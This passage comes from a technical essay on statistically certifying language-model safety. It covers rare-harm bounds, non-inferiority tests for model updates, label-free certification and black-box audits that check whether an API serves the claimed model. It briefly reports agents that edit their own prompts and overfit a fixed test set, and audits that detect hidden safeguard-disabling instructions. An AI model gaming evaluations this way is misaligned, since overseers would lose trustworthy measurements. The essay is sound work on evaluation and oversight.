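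Developers' reports often lack the numbers for such a calculation. In a preliminary review of nine documents that AI developers published between 2023 and 2025, Kaur found only one harm result that gave the exact number of both failures and trials.

### Failures too rare to sample

Engineers faced this problem with safety-critical software long before language models. Butler and Finelli's 1993 paper *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Such a system would run for an average of about 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, between failures. Testing 10,000 copies at once would cut the average wait for a failure to 114 years.

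They noted an exception for systems that rarely receive inputs in use but that testers can run quickly. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the wait falls to 16 days. A chat assistant is closer to this case, because testers can run many conversations at once. But bounding its harm rate at one in a billion still takes about 3 billion clean trials.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by Bayesian reasoning. If a program has run for t hours without failing, and the observer started with no useful beliefs about its failure rate, it has an even chance of running for at least another t hours. Similarly, after 500 clean prompts, there is about an even chance that the next 500 will be clean too. Greater confidence has to come from other evidence. In one of their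 examples, an observer who wants to conclude from 1,000 hours of failure-free testing that the median time to failure is a million hours must essentially have believed that before testing.

Newer methods try to estimate the probability of rare failures without waiting for them to appear in ordinary sampling. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) studies probabilities between 10^-5 and 10^-9, where ordinary sampling is computationally infeasible. Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They sample from an altered model that gives harmful replies more often, then weight each reply by its probability under the original model relative to the altered one. With 500 samples, they can estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000.

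Kaur says that her boundary would move if an adaptive method needed fewer than about 1/p trials. Importance sampling may achieve this for replies to a given prompt, but it requires access to the model's weights and gives an estimate instead of a guaranteed upper bound. The estimate can be too low if the altered model used for sampling seldom produces some of the harmful replies that the original can give.

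Nazeri and colleagues compute a guaranteed lower bound on the probability that a model gives a harmful reply to a given prompt. They search for harmful replies and add up their exact probabilities under the model, so the bound has no sampling error. If the search finds no harmful replies, the bound is zero, which doesn't rule out harm.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) takes a third approach, extrapolating from the riskiest queries in a set of 1,000 to the riskiest among 100,000 deployment queries. Its forecasts were accurate for several kinds of behaviour but could be sensitive to the choice of evaluation set.

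### Related prompts count for less

The rule of three assumes independent trials. Suites often contain families of prompts, such as ten wordings of one request, and a model that passes one wording is more likely to pass the others. A common correction replaces n with the effective sample size, n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ), where m is the number of prompts per family and ρ is the correlation between results within a family.

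If the correlation within families is ρ = 0.1, 520 prompts in families of ten count as about 274 independent prompts, and in families of 25 as about 153. The rule of three then gives upper bounds on the failure rate of 1.1% and 2.0%, compared with 0.6% if all 520 prompts were independent. Kaur describes this adjustment as a first-order approximation and recommends modelling the correlation directly. If each family of ten has its own failure rate, drawn from a beta distribution with the same correlation, the bound is 0.82%. If whole families pass or fail together, the 520 prompts count as only 52, and the bound is 5.6%.

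Repeated replies to the same prompt form a family too. Kaur cites the example of Anthropic's report on Claude 2, which counted 4 flagged prompts out of 328. If each prompt is one trial, the 95% interval for the rate of flagged prompts runs from 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five replies to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, and did not report how many of them were harmful. The rate of harmful replies matters most to users, since they receive individual replies, but it can't be calculated from the report.

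Repairs can also invalidate the bound. If the engineers patch the assistant after every failure and rerun the same 500 prompts until it passes them all, they have fitted the assistant to those prompts. Drawing fresh prompts for each attempt only partly solves this. An assistant with a harm rate of 0.6%, right at the bound, has about a 5% chance of a clean result each time, so if the patches don't change that rate, it has about an even chance of at least one clean result in 14 attempts. The shop has to count every attempt, including the failed ones.

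### Prompts that match real use

Littlewood and Strigini required test cases to be statistically representative of operational use, and test prompts must be representative too. Suppose the shop draws its 500 prompts from last year's messages and then starts selling swimming-pool chemicals, which 2% of customers now ask about. The clean result bounds the harm rate on the other 98% of messages at 0.6%, but the assistant could breach on every question about pool chemicals, so the bound for all messages is about 2.6%. In general, the harm rate in use is at most the harm rate in testing plus the total variation distance between the two distributions of prompts.

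Public suites can be much further from ordinary use. Kaur compared the AdvBench and HarmBench suites with 9,089 real queries to chatbots. On two measures of text similarity, the suites' prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. The suites were written to imitate attackers, not ordinary users, so this difference doesn't mean that they are badly designed. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could show how good the imitation is.

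Small differences in wording can also affect how likely a model is to give a harmful reply. Angell and colleagues had another model reword harmful requests without trying to defeat any safeguards. For one request, they estimated the probability of a harmful reply from Llama-3.1-8B at about 1 in 8 million with the original wording and 28% with the worst of 25 rewordings. A suite that contains only the original wording would miss nearly all of this risk.

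Sometimes it is useful to test a rare type of message separately instead of sampling from the ordinary distribution. If one message in 1,000 asks about mixing cleaners, a random draw of 500 messages has a 61% chance of including none. The shop can instead draw 500 messages from those questions alone. If the assistant passes them all, its harm rate on such questions is below 0.6%, so they cause breaches in fewer than about 6 in a million of all messages. This calculation assumes that customers keep asking questions in the same proportions, so it fails for attackers, who can repeat any message that works.

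### Harms that the scorer misses

The bound applies to the failures the scorer records. If the scorer catches a fraction s of breaches, the recorded rate is s × p, and a clean result bounds the true rate p at about 3/(sn). With 500 prompts, a scorer that catches half of all breaches raises the bound from 0.6% to 1.2%, and one that catches a tenth raises it to 6%. Kaur notes that her theorems likewise apply to the harm rate under whatever scoring rule the tester uses. A more sensitive rule raises the recorded rate and can move a harm from below her boundary to above it.

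As trials become easier to run, more of the remaining doubt concerns the scorer. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, noted that faster computers had made very long tests feasible, so confidence now depended more on whether the test equipment and the method for judging outputs could be trusted. They also denied having set a fixed numerical limit on what testing could establish, because the limit depends on the system and the evidence available.

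The shop can estimate s by giving the scorer replies that people have identified as breaches. If the scorer catches 45 out of 50, s is about 0.9 and the bound rises only slightly, to about 0.67%. This estimate holds only if the 50 breaches resemble those the assistant would produce, and after a clean result the engineers have no examples of those.

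## Showing that a new model is no worse than the old one

The shop already has an assistant, so before replacing it the engineers mainly want to know how the candidate's harm rate compares with the incumbent's. They need to show non-inferiority, which means that the candidate is worse by less than a tolerance fixed before the test. If the candidate passes all 500 prompts drawn at random from customers' messages, they can conclude with 95% confidence that its harm rate is below 0.6%, and therefore that it is less than 0.6 percentage points worse than any incumbent. If it fails some prompts, or the tolerance is smaller than 0.6 points, the engineers have to estimate the difference between the two models' harm rates and decide how to treat the uncertainty in the estimate.

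### Three release rules

Let D be the candidate's true mean score minus the incumbent's, where higher scores are better. Let D̂ be the estimate of D from the test data, σ its standard error (how much it typically varies from sample to sample), and ε the tolerance. Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, distinguish three rules for releasing a candidate:

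- **Point estimate:** release if D̂ ≥ −ε.
- **No detected harm:** release if D̂ + zσ ≥ −ε.
- **Non-inferiority:** release if D̂ − zσ ≥ −ε.

For 95% confidence, z is 1.645. The second rule blocks a candidate only if it exceeds the tolerance even on an optimistic reading of the data. The third releases a candidate only if it stays within the tolerance on a pessimistic reading.

In their example, the candidate's true score is 20 points below the incumbent's, the tolerance is 5 points and the standard error is 10 points. (About 30 prompts per model would give that standard error if the pass rates were 90% and 70%.) Under the second rule, the estimated difference has to be above −5 − 16.45 = −21.45 points. The true difference of −20 is above this threshold, so a normally distributed estimate passes with probability 0.558. Under the third rule, the estimate has to be above −5 + 16.45 = 11.45 points,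 which is more than three standard errors above the true difference, so it passes with probability 0.00083.

The same formulas give the release probabilities for this harmful candidate at other standard errors:

| Standard error | Point estimate | No detected harm | Non-inferiority |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 points | 0.227 | 0.815 | 0.0083 |
| 10 points | 0.067 | 0.558 | 0.00083 |
| 5 points | 0.001 | 0.088 | 0.000002 |

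Under the second rule, a developer can improve a bad candidate's chances of release by testing it less. The third rule gives a candidate beyond the tolerance at most a 5% chance of release, however little it is tested, and too little testing mostly keeps good candidates out.

Developers often use the first rule with a tolerance of zero, accepting any update that scores higher on validation data. *BRIDGE* (Sunaryono, 2026), a single-author preprint, checked such updates on data that had been set aside from the start. The models were conventional classifiers, not language models. Across five collections of tasks, between 12.5% and 25.6% of the accepted updates were no better than the model they replaced. The share was 38% to 64% for validation gains of half a point or less, and at most 4% for gains above two points. Sunaryono's alternative selects an update on one set of data, tests it on another,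 and accepts it only if a lower bound on the gain exceeds a margin. Under this rule, at most 1.7% of accepted updates were no better than the old model. The rule is stricter than non-inferiority because it requires the new model to be better.

### Pairs, slices and a fallback

Zhang and colleagues run both models on the same prompts and analyse the difference in score on each one. This usually gives a more precise estimate of the difference between the models than using separate prompts, because a prompt that is hard for one model tends to be hard for the other. Suppose each of the shop's assistants fails 5% of prompts, including 3% that both fail. The standard error of the difference in failure rates is 1.4 percentage points if each assistant is tested on a separate set of 500 prompts, but 0.9 if both are tested on the same 500, because the 3% that both fail cancel out.

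They also divide the examples into slices, such as languages, topics or groups of customers, and fix a tolerance for each one in advance. A candidate passes only if it passes the non-inferiority test on every slice. Statisticians call this an intersection–union test, and it needs no correction for the number of slices. An unsafe candidate exceeds the tolerance on at least one slice. It has at most a 5% chance of passing the test on that slice, so it has at most a 5% chance of passing on all of them.

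Under the no-detected-harm rule, a developer who tests 32 slices will get false alarms unless each test requires stronger evidence of harm, and such tests miss more real harm. Zhang and colleagues simulated a candidate on 32 slices with 512 examples each. It lost 2.2 points on one slice, exceeding the 2-point tolerance, and gained 8 points on each of the others, so its average score was 7.7 points higher than the incumbent's. Over 20,000 trials, the no-detected-harm rule released the candidate 99.7% of the time, the point estimate rule 41%, and the non-inferiority rule 2.6%.

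This candidate is only 0.2 points beyond the tolerance, so failing to detect the harm is not surprising. But by the same calculation, a candidate that lost 5 points on that slice would still pass the no-detected-harm rule about a third of the time.

More slices make it harder for a good candidate to pass. A simulated candidate that gained one point on every slice passed 96% of the time with one slice, 69% with eight and 24% with 32. With 2,048 examples per slice it practically always passed, but 32 slices of that size require 65,536 examples.

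If a candidate fails, the developer keeps the incumbent unchanged. This fallback needs no test because the incumbent is by definition no different from itself. It protects customers only from a change for the worse, so if the incumbent already gives dangerous advice about cleaners, customers will keep getting it.

The 5% is the chance that the procedure releases a given unsafe candidate, not the share of released candidates that are unsafe. Suppose a developer proposes 100 candidates, 90 of them unsafe, and each of the ten safe ones has a 24% chance of passing. The procedure may then release an average of 4.5 unsafe candidates and 2.4 safe ones, so most of its releases could be unsafe.

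The only experiments with trained models in Zhang and colleagues' preprint use small networks that recognise handwritten digits, not language models. Each digit is a slice, and the tolerance is 3 points. In each of ten runs, the researchers continued training a network, blended the old and new parameters, and chose a blend for release, but none of the chosen blends passed. In five runs, they continued training on the digits 0 to 4 only, which cut overall accuracy from 94.8% to 73.0%, and blending restored it to about 95%. In the other five, they continued training on all ten digits, which raised accuracy to 95.9% before blending.

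The cause was a lack of data. With about 36 test images per digit, the confidence bound lies 41 points below the observed difference. To pass, a candidate would have to score 38 points higher than the incumbent on every digit, which is impossible when the incumbent's accuracy is over 90%. For two equally accurate networks, the gap between the bound and the observed difference would have to shrink to 3 points, which takes about 6,658 images per digit.

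That number is partly due to the bound they used, which uses only the range of possible scores. A bound on the rate of lost answers can be tighter. If a candidate keeps every correct answer on 99 images, we can be 95% confident that its true rate of lost answers is below 3%, and therefore that it is less than 3 points worse. With 36 images and no lost answers, the bound is 8%.

### Searching for a candidate that passes

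The 5% limit assumes that the developer picks one candidate before seeing the certification results. Suppose the engineers instead train 100 candidates and release any that passes. Zhang and colleagues simulated this with 100 candidates, all slightly beyond the tolerance. Each one alone would have passed about 3.6% of the time, but at least one of the 100 passed in 97.5% of trials. Testing each candidate at a level of 5%/100 brought harmful releases down to 3.0%. (The simulated candidates' results were independent. Variants of one assistant tend to pass and fail together, so the uncorrected error would grow more slowly.)

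Two other remedies avoid such strict tests. The engineers can pick one candidate using separate development data and certify only that one, or they can test the candidates in a fixed order and stop at the first failure. With a fixed order, an unsafe candidate can be released only if the first unsafe one in the order passes, and the chance of that is at most 5%.

Feedback from one test can also influence the design of the next candidate. Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues (2019), in *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci*, calculated how much larger the test set must be to allow for this. If developers learn whether each of H candidates passed, there are 2^H possible sequences of results, and each could lead them to a different next candidate. They must therefore divide the permitted error by 2^H instead of H. The sample size depends only on the logarithm of this number,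 so it grows in proportion to H.

Measuring the accuracy of 32 models to within 5 points, with a one in 10,000 chance of any error, takes 2,536 examples if the developers see no results and 6,279 if they see every pass or fail. For a precision of one point, the numbers are about 63,000 and 157,000. The smaller sizes are also enough if the developers get a new test set as soon as a candidate passes, because until then they have seen only failures. These sizes assume that the developers learn one bit per candidate. Engineers who read the failed conversations learn much more, so the calculation doesn't cover them.

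Automated systems can quickly use up a test set. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026), another single-author preprint, studied small language-model agents that repeatedly edited their own prompts and kept any edit that scored higher on the same 40 problems. When no real gain was available, the agents kept 13 to 21 edits per run, and 72% to 100% of these brought no improvement on fresh problems. The weakest agent lost 4.9 points of accuracy.

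ZayxShawn's replacement rule treats the comparison as a series of bets. The agent starts with a wealth of 1 and considers only problems that exactly one of the two versions solves. It multiplies its wealth by 1.5 when the new version wins and by 0.5 when the old one does, and it accepts the edit if the wealth reaches 20, which takes at least eight wins. If the new version is no better, the bets are at best fair, so the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most one in 20, even if the agent checks after every problem and stops whenever it likes. With this rule, the agents kept almost no edits when there was nothing to gain. However, the proof treats each candidate as fixed, while the agents use earlier results on the same problems to produce the next one, and ZayxShawn relies on experiments to cover that reuse.

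### Certifying an update without labels

An evaluator can sometimes show non-inferiority without judging any outputs. Suppose the shop uses a small model to sort incoming messages into refunds, deliveries and product questions. If the new version puts a message in the same category as the old one, either both are right or both are wrong. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) builds a certification procedure called DISCERN on this observation.

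Let f(x) and g(x) be the incumbent's and the candidate's outputs for message x, and let y be the correct label. A scoring rule s gives each output a score between 0 and 1. The difference on one message is

d = s(g(x), y) − s(f(x), y).

If f(x) = g(x), then d = 0. Otherwise d lies between −1 and 1. Write A = 1 when the outputs differ and A = 0 when they agree, and let ρ be the probability that they differ. Since d = d·A on every message,

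D = E[d] = E[d·A], and therefore |D| ≤ ρ.

If the disagreement rate ρ is below the tolerance, the candidate is non-inferior, even if nobody knows which version was right. The bound holds for every scoring rule that depends only on the output and the label, including rules the shop hasn't written yet. By the rule of three, 300 random messages sorted identically show that ρ is below 1%. DISCERN needs more messages because its bounds stay valid however often the engineers check the results and whenever they stop.

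If ρ is too high, people have to label some messages, but only ones on which the versions disagree. DISCERN draws a random sample of the disagreements and weights each label by the inverse of its chance of selection, which keeps the estimate of D unbiased. Another model can help set those chances. If those chances are poorly set, the shop needs more labels, but the guarantee still holds. However, the estimate is biased if selection depends on the outcome, for example if the shop labels a message because a customer complained about the result.

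Only a fraction ρ of messages have a nonzero d, so the variance of d is at most ρ, and about ρ/ε² messages are enough for a standard error of about ε. Only a fraction ρ of these need labels, or about ρ²/ε². With ρ = 10% and ε = 1%, this is 1,000 messages and 100 labels, both multiplied by a factor that depends on the confidence level. An auditor who doesn't compare the outputs first has to label all the messages. Balachandran proves that, when ρ is at least 2ε, no method can improve on either rate by more than logarithmic factors. Renggli and colleagues had already proposed labelling only disagreements. With their method, 2,188 labels per update were enough for a one-point tolerance if no more than a tenth of the outputs changed.

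Balachandran tested DISCERN on 715 pairs of classifiers and 70 pairs of fine-tuned language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. In the main set of tests, it raised an alarm in 651 of the 660 runs where the update lowered performance by at least 2 points, and never when the update did no harm. Among 1,672 runs with updates it could properly certify, 56% needed no labels. In the 163 of those 1,672 runs where the disagreement rate was above 1%, the median was 327 labels, compared with 2,906 for labelling every message.

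The preprint's abstract gives an error rate of 0.0002 next to a total of more than 14,000 test runs, or "streams", but the rate comes from only 4,290 of them. The confidence interval missed the true difference in one of those 4,290. The exact total is 14,233, which adds up correctly. The preprint also counts 2,352 streams for its pilot in one table and 3,336 in another. For the language models, the interval missed in 3 of 140 streams, or about 2%, which is within the 5% allowed but about 90 times the rate in the abstract.

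Most of the harmless updates were tiny, such as retraining with a new random seed or storing the parameters with less precision. Their median disagreement rates were at most 0.05%. A full version change is much larger. In the Gemma update that Sheng and Lu tested, accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on average across multiple-choice questions, mathematics and programming, so the versions must have disagreed on at least about a fifth of the questions on average. An evaluator could not certify a useful tolerance for that update without labels, and labelling only the disagreements would reduce the number of labels needed by a factor of about five at most.

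A more basic limitation is that two chat assistants hardly ever write exactly the same reply, and an assistant that samples its replies will often differ even from an exact copy of itself. The disagreement rate is then close to 1, and the bound allows a loss of nearly 100 points. Balachandran explicitly leaves out open-ended text that a judge has to grade. An extension covers numerical outputs when a small change in the output can change the score only slightly, but it doesn't cover free text. The shop could still use DISCERN for decisions such as approving or refusing a refund, as long as the decision alone determines the score.

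### A better average with new harms

Suppose the incumbent gives a harmful reply to 1% of messages and the candidate to a different 0.5%, and each model always gives the same reply to a given message. For every 10,000 messages, the update removes 100 harmful replies and adds 50. The candidate's harm rate is half a percentage point lower, so the candidate is non-inferior at any tolerance, and with enough data the engineers could show that it is better.

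But the candidate doesn't refine the incumbent. The incumbent was certain to reply safely to those 50 messages and the candidate is certain not to, so the customers who send them are worse off. The candidate also fails the weaker requirement of being right wherever the incumbent was right.

A random sample of 500 messages has a 92% chance of including at least one of the new harms, so the paired results will usually contain a counterexample to refinement. An engineer who looks only at the difference in averages will miss it.

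Testing by slice helps if the new harms are concentrated. If they all fall among questions about pool chemicals, which make up 2% of messages, the candidate fails a quarter of that slice. If they are scattered in proportion to the old ones, every slice improves and the candidate passes. Smaller slices bring the test closer to refinement, and with one slice per prompt it becomes the test-by-test comparison up to a tolerance. Each slice needs its own sample, however, so the cost rises quickly. (*Where Did the Update Go?* (2026) takes a different approach, tying its certificates to a region of change declared in advance.)

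The engineers could also set a limit on the rate of new harms instead of the net change. In the example this rate is 0.5%, regardless of what the update fixed elsewhere. If 3,000 random prompts produced no new harms, the rate would be below 0.1%. For assistants that sample their replies, running each prompt once overstates the rate, because even an exact copy can fail by chance where the original passed.

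Lost answers are common enough in practice for this to matter. On one set of programming problems, Sheng and Lu found that each of five updates broke between 17 and 40 of the 121 to 296 solutions that the old version had got right. They also tried keeping the old model for the 10% of requests that looked most likely to go wrong. This helps only if it restores more lost answers than it gives up newly correct ones, and only one of the three cases they describe had a clear net gain, of 1.8 points. No single warning sign worked best for every task and update.

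### Errors over a series of updates

Suppose the shop tests 20 unacceptable candidates over several years, each with a 5% chance of a false certificate. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false certificate is 64%. The 5% in ZayxShawn's rule also applies to each candidate separately, so an agent that tries 100 useless edits may accept five of them on average.

Researchers who study medical software call the resulting decline bio-creep. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) treats the evaluation of each proposed update as one test in an ongoing series of hypothesis tests and limits error rates across the whole series. In its simulations, bio-creep occurred regularly under policies without such limits. Policies with the limits controlled bio-creep and still approved most of the useful updates they would have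 approved without them.

A simple way to control the error across the whole series is to fix a total error probability and divide it among the updates. Balachandran suggests shares proportional to 1/k² for the k-th update, because these add up to a finite total however many updates follow. With a total of 5%, the first update gets about 3%, the tenth 0.03% and the hundredth 0.0003%. The data needed grows only with the logarithm of the inverse share, so the hundredth test needs roughly 3.6 times as much as the first. With probability at least 95%, the shop then never issues a false certificate. This holds even if the candidates depend on all earlier results, provided that each test uses fresh messages.

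Even if every certificate in a series is correct, the final model can be worse than the first, because the losses allowed at each step add up. Zhang and colleagues suggest setting a limit on the total loss, in addition to comparing new models with a fixed reference model.

These guarantees also depend on the messages still coming from the same distribution. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) notes that the earlier methods for medical software control errors only under that assumption. When Balachandran simulated changing traffic, DISCERN's 95% intervals missed the running average difference in 6.4% of streams when the change was gradual and 15.9% when it came in bursts. Starting a new interval every 2,000 messages reduced the misses to 0.01% of intervals under gradual change and 6.5% under bursts. But each interval then covers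 only its own 2,000 messages, so a certificate from the spring doesn't show that the candidate is non-inferior on the questions customers ask in summer.

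## Testing whether, and where, two models differ

A model can also change without an announced update. Suppose the shop's assistant runs on an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) served by an outside company. The company could cut costs by storing the parameters with less precision or by sending some requests to a smaller model. The shop's certificates apply only to the model it tested, so the engineers want to check that they are still getting that model.

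In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) treat this as a two-sample problem. Let P(y | x) and Q(y | x) be the probabilities that a trusted copy and the service give reply y to prompt x. The null hypothesis is that P = Q on every prompt in a chosen set. The tester collects replies from both and rejects the hypothesis if the two samples differ by more than chance would explain.

Long replies hardly ever repeat, so a test that counts identical replies needs a great many samples. Their most effective test counts matching positions instead. Write k(y, z) for the number of positions at which replies y and z have the same token. The distance between the models on a prompt is

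E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2E[k(y, z)],

where y and y′ are separate replies from one model, and z and z′ from the other. If the models are the same, replies from different models match as often as replies from one model, and the distance is zero. To find out how large a value chance can produce, the tester can shuffle the replies between the two samples many times and recalculate.

A test's power is its probability of detecting a particular difference. With 25 prompts and an average of ten replies to each, the test had a median power of 77.4% for detecting reduced precision and watermarking (adding hidden statistical patterns to the text). In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues audited 31 commercial services offering Llama models, at less than a dollar each, and the test flagged 11.

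A distance based on counting matching words can miss a dangerous change. Suppose the incumbent replies "bleach unsafe" or "soap safe", each half the time, and the candidate replies "bleach safe" or "soap unsafe", also each half the time. In both models, the first word is "bleach" half the time and the second word is "safe" half the time. The distance depends only on these word-by-word frequencies, so it is zero, and collecting more samples would not reveal the change.

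### What other tests need and detect

The test in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) needs only one reply per prompt from the service, but it also requires a trusted local copy of the model. For each of 100 prompts, the researchers draw 100 local replies. They score every reply by how low the trusted model ranks its tokens by likelihood, then record where the service's reply falls among the local ones. If the models are the same, every position is equally likely. The test readily detected hidden instructions that switch off a model's safeguards, and it detected fine-tuning (further training on new examples) within one pass through the data. It was moderately good at detecting versions with 4-bit parameters and largely missed 8-bit versions.

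Some services return the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens along with the text. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send such a service the single letter "x" and request one token. Because the log-probabilities fluctuate even when the model hasn't changed, the researchers compare averages over repeated requests. Their method can detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that trains small added matrices, is harder to detect because it changes the parameters much less.

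Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 services hourly for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. They asked four providers about them, but none confirmed a change. Two never answered and two declined to give details. The method can't distinguish a new model from new hardware.

Honest providers choose different temperatures, repetition penalties and default system prompts, so their replies can differ even when they serve the same model. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, allow for this by testing against a set of 16 to 19 legitimate configurations. They calculate how surprising each reply is under the model the provider claims to serve, adjust one temperature to fit the whole batch, and count the replies that remain very surprising. The provider fails if the count exceeds a threshold that covers every legitimate configuration.

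With 200 requests, the test had a power of at least 69% in 13 of 16 settings in which a substitute model answered a tenth of the requests. One deployment of the claimed model's previous release was harder to catch. When it answered a quarter of 400 requests, the power was 98% with a fixed temperature and replies of at most 30 tokens, but only 7% with the provider's default settings and replies of up to 400 tokens. When Mei and colleagues calibrated adapted versions of the two earlier text-based tests to the same legitimate configurations, neither detected the main substitutes at a rate of one request in ten. (The preprint comes from a company, TokenRhythm, and compares its own method with its own adaptations of the others.)

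| Test | What the tester needs | What it can detect | What it tends to miss | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Matching positions | text from both models | 4-bit and 8-bit versions, watermarks, fine-tuning, other models | the change from 32-bit to 16-bit parameters | under $1 per audit |
| Ranks | text from the service; a trusted local copy | 4-bit versions, hidden instructions, fine-tuning | 8-bit versions | 100 short requests and 10,000 local replies |
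| Log-probabilities | a service that returns them (23% of those Chauvin and colleagues could reach through one large gateway) | one step of ordinary fine-tuning | small LoRA updates | $0.14 a year for hourly requests, against $146 for matching positions |
| Surprising replies | text from the service; the claimed model's parameters | another model answering a tenth of requests | long replies from one deployment of the previous release | under $0.16 and 2 to 8 minutes of GPU time |

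### Why finding no difference is not enough

These tests limit the chance of a false alarm, usually to 5%, but not the chance of missing a real difference. When Zhu and colleagues compared copies of a model on two kinds of GPU, their test seldom found a difference, and they wrote that it had correctly confirmed behavioural equivalence. The copies were the same model, but the test result alone couldn't have shown that. Averaged over different rates of substitution, the same test flagged the 8-bit version of Gemma only about 5% of the time, which is how often it would flag an identical model.

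More sophisticated statistics can't remove this problem. Suppose the candidate behaves exactly like the incumbent, except that one reply in 1,000 on average becomes harmful. A sample of 250 replies has a 0.999^250, or 78%, chance of containing none of the new harmful replies, in which case the engineers see what the incumbent would have produced. Any test with a 5% false-alarm rate therefore has at most a 5% + 22% = 27% chance of detecting the change.

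To support a claim of equivalence, the engineers have to reverse the hypotheses. They assume that the models differ by more than a tolerance, and claim equivalence only if the data rule this out in both directions. They check that a 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within the tolerance on either side of zero, which amounts to two one-sided tests at 5%. Non-inferiority requires only one of these tests.

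Suppose each assistant refuses ten of 50 messages, with a separate random sample for each. The observed difference is zero, so a test of equality finds no significant difference. But the 90% interval runs from −13 to +13 percentage points, which is too wide to support a claim of equivalence within five points. If each refuses 100 of 500 messages, the interval narrows to about four points either way and supports the claim. A smaller sample therefore makes a test of equality more likely to miss a real difference, and it also makes equivalence harder to show.

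The result then covers refusal rates only. Two assistants can refuse equally often while refusing different customers or giving different advice.

### Declaring in advance what will change

Testing whether two models are equal is unsuitable when the developer wants to change the model's behaviour. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model on computer code and could detect the change from its continuations of Wikipedia passages, with power above 50% after 42 training steps. Any useful update would probably fail such a test. The disagreement rate that DISCERN uses has a similar weakness, because it counts intended changes along with unintended ones.

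In *Where Did the Update Go?*, a two-author preprint, Usama and Qadir propose that the developer declare before training which inputs the update should affect. They call this region the declared change envelope. Suppose the shop wants its assistant to hand all questions about pool chemicals over to staff. The envelope E consists of messages about pool chemicals, and the decision is what the assistant does with a message: answer it, hand it over, or start a refund. Leakage is the probability of a changed decision outside the envelope:

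λ = P(d_old(x) ≠ d_new(x) | x is outside E).

A procedure that issues certificates for tolerance ε and error rate α must issue one with probability at most α whenever λ exceeds ε. Only changes count, so nobody has to judge whether a decision was right, and improvements outside the envelope also count as leakage.

The developer publishes a hash, a short code calculated from the envelope's description, so that nobody can alter the description unnoticed. If developers could choose the envelope after training, they could draw it around whatever had changed and report zero leakage. An envelope that contains every input also has zero leakage, so a certificate has to state what share of traffic the envelope covers. (Regulators have started to accept some changes that developers declare in advance, which gives such certificates a practical use.)

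A leakage certificate also limits harm outside the envelope. If at most 5% of decisions there change, then by the argument behind DISCERN, any score that depends only on the message and the decision falls by at most five points. This limit still allows a lot of harm. If the shop receives 10,000 messages a week and 2% concern pool chemicals, a leakage of 5% means 490 changed decisions a week on other subjects, and the certificate doesn't rule out that all of them are breaches.

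### 59 messages or 158

Suppose the engineers want to certify leakage below 5% with 95% confidence, and they observe no changed decisions outside the envelope. If they fix the number of messages in advance, they need the smallest n for which

0.95^n ≤ 0.05.

This gives n = 59. Suppose one decision changes among the first 59 messages. If the engineers had planned on 93 messages, they could have certified the update with at most one change. But if they run the extra 34 only after failing the first check, an update with exactly 5% leakage gets two chances to pass. It has a 4.8% chance of passing the first check and a 2.6% chance of failing the first but passing the second, so the total error is 7.5%. More frequent checks increase the error further. In a simulation by Usama and Qadir, engineers who recalculated an ordinary 95% bound every five messages falsely certified 33% of updates whose leakage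 was exactly at a 2% tolerance.

Their main bound remains valid whenever the engineers stop. Like the betting rule in PACE, it starts with a wealth of 1 and requires a wealth of 20. It spreads the initial stake evenly over every possible leakage rate q from 0 to 1. After t messages with no changed decisions, the wealth from betting against a leakage of ε is

∫₀¹ (1 − q)^t dq / (1 − ε)^t = 1 / [(t + 1)(1 − ε)^t].

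For ε = 5%, this is 19.9 after 157 messages and 20.8 after 158, so the certificate requires 158. The extra 99 messages are needed so that the engineers can stop at any time and the bound covers every tolerance at once. If they fix the tolerance in advance, a second test in the preprint puts half the stake on zero leakage and needs 68 messages. These are all counts of messages outside the envelope, and any observed leaks increase the number needed.

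### How far updates leak

Usama and Qadir measured leakage on a pool of 34,136 multiple-choice and classification questions from eleven domains. A model's decision was the answer letter it preferred. They trained Qwen and Llama models with LoRA to improve on medical or legal questions, or to follow a new policy of labelling science and technology news as business.

Only about 7% to 36% of the decisions changed by these domain and policy updates were inside the declared scope. The medical update to Qwen changed 22.1% of decisions on medical questions and 9.9% on everything else. Since medical questions made up only 18.4% of the pool, two-thirds of the changes were outside the scope. Ordinary accuracy figures did not show this: outside the scope, 7.7% of answers switched between right and wrong, but accuracy rose by 1.1 points.

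The policy update leaked more, at 21.8% for Qwen and 30.5% for Llama, partly because of the format of the training questions. "Business" was always option C and "science and technology" always option D, so the models learned to prefer C to D on unrelated questions. Shuffling the options reduced leakage to 7.9% and 11.4%.

Predictions of which decisions would change outside an update's scope were little better than chance when based on a description of the update's purpose. For the medical and legal updates, most of these changes were on questions where the incumbent had been nearly undecided. Engineers looking for out-of-scope changes could start with such questions.

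Leakage also closely followed the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the old and new answer probabilities outside the scope. For old probabilities p and new probabilities q, this divergence is Σ p(y) ln[p(y)/q(y)]. Its average had a rank correlation of 0.94 with leakage over 256 trained variants. The two are mathematically connected:

1. Suppose the incumbent's favourite answer leads the runner-up by g.
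2. To change the decision, an update has to close this gap, so it must move the probabilities of the two answers involved by at least g in total.
3. The total variation distance is then at least g/2.
4. By Pinsker's inequality, total variation distance is at most √(KL/2), so the KL divergence is at least g²/2.

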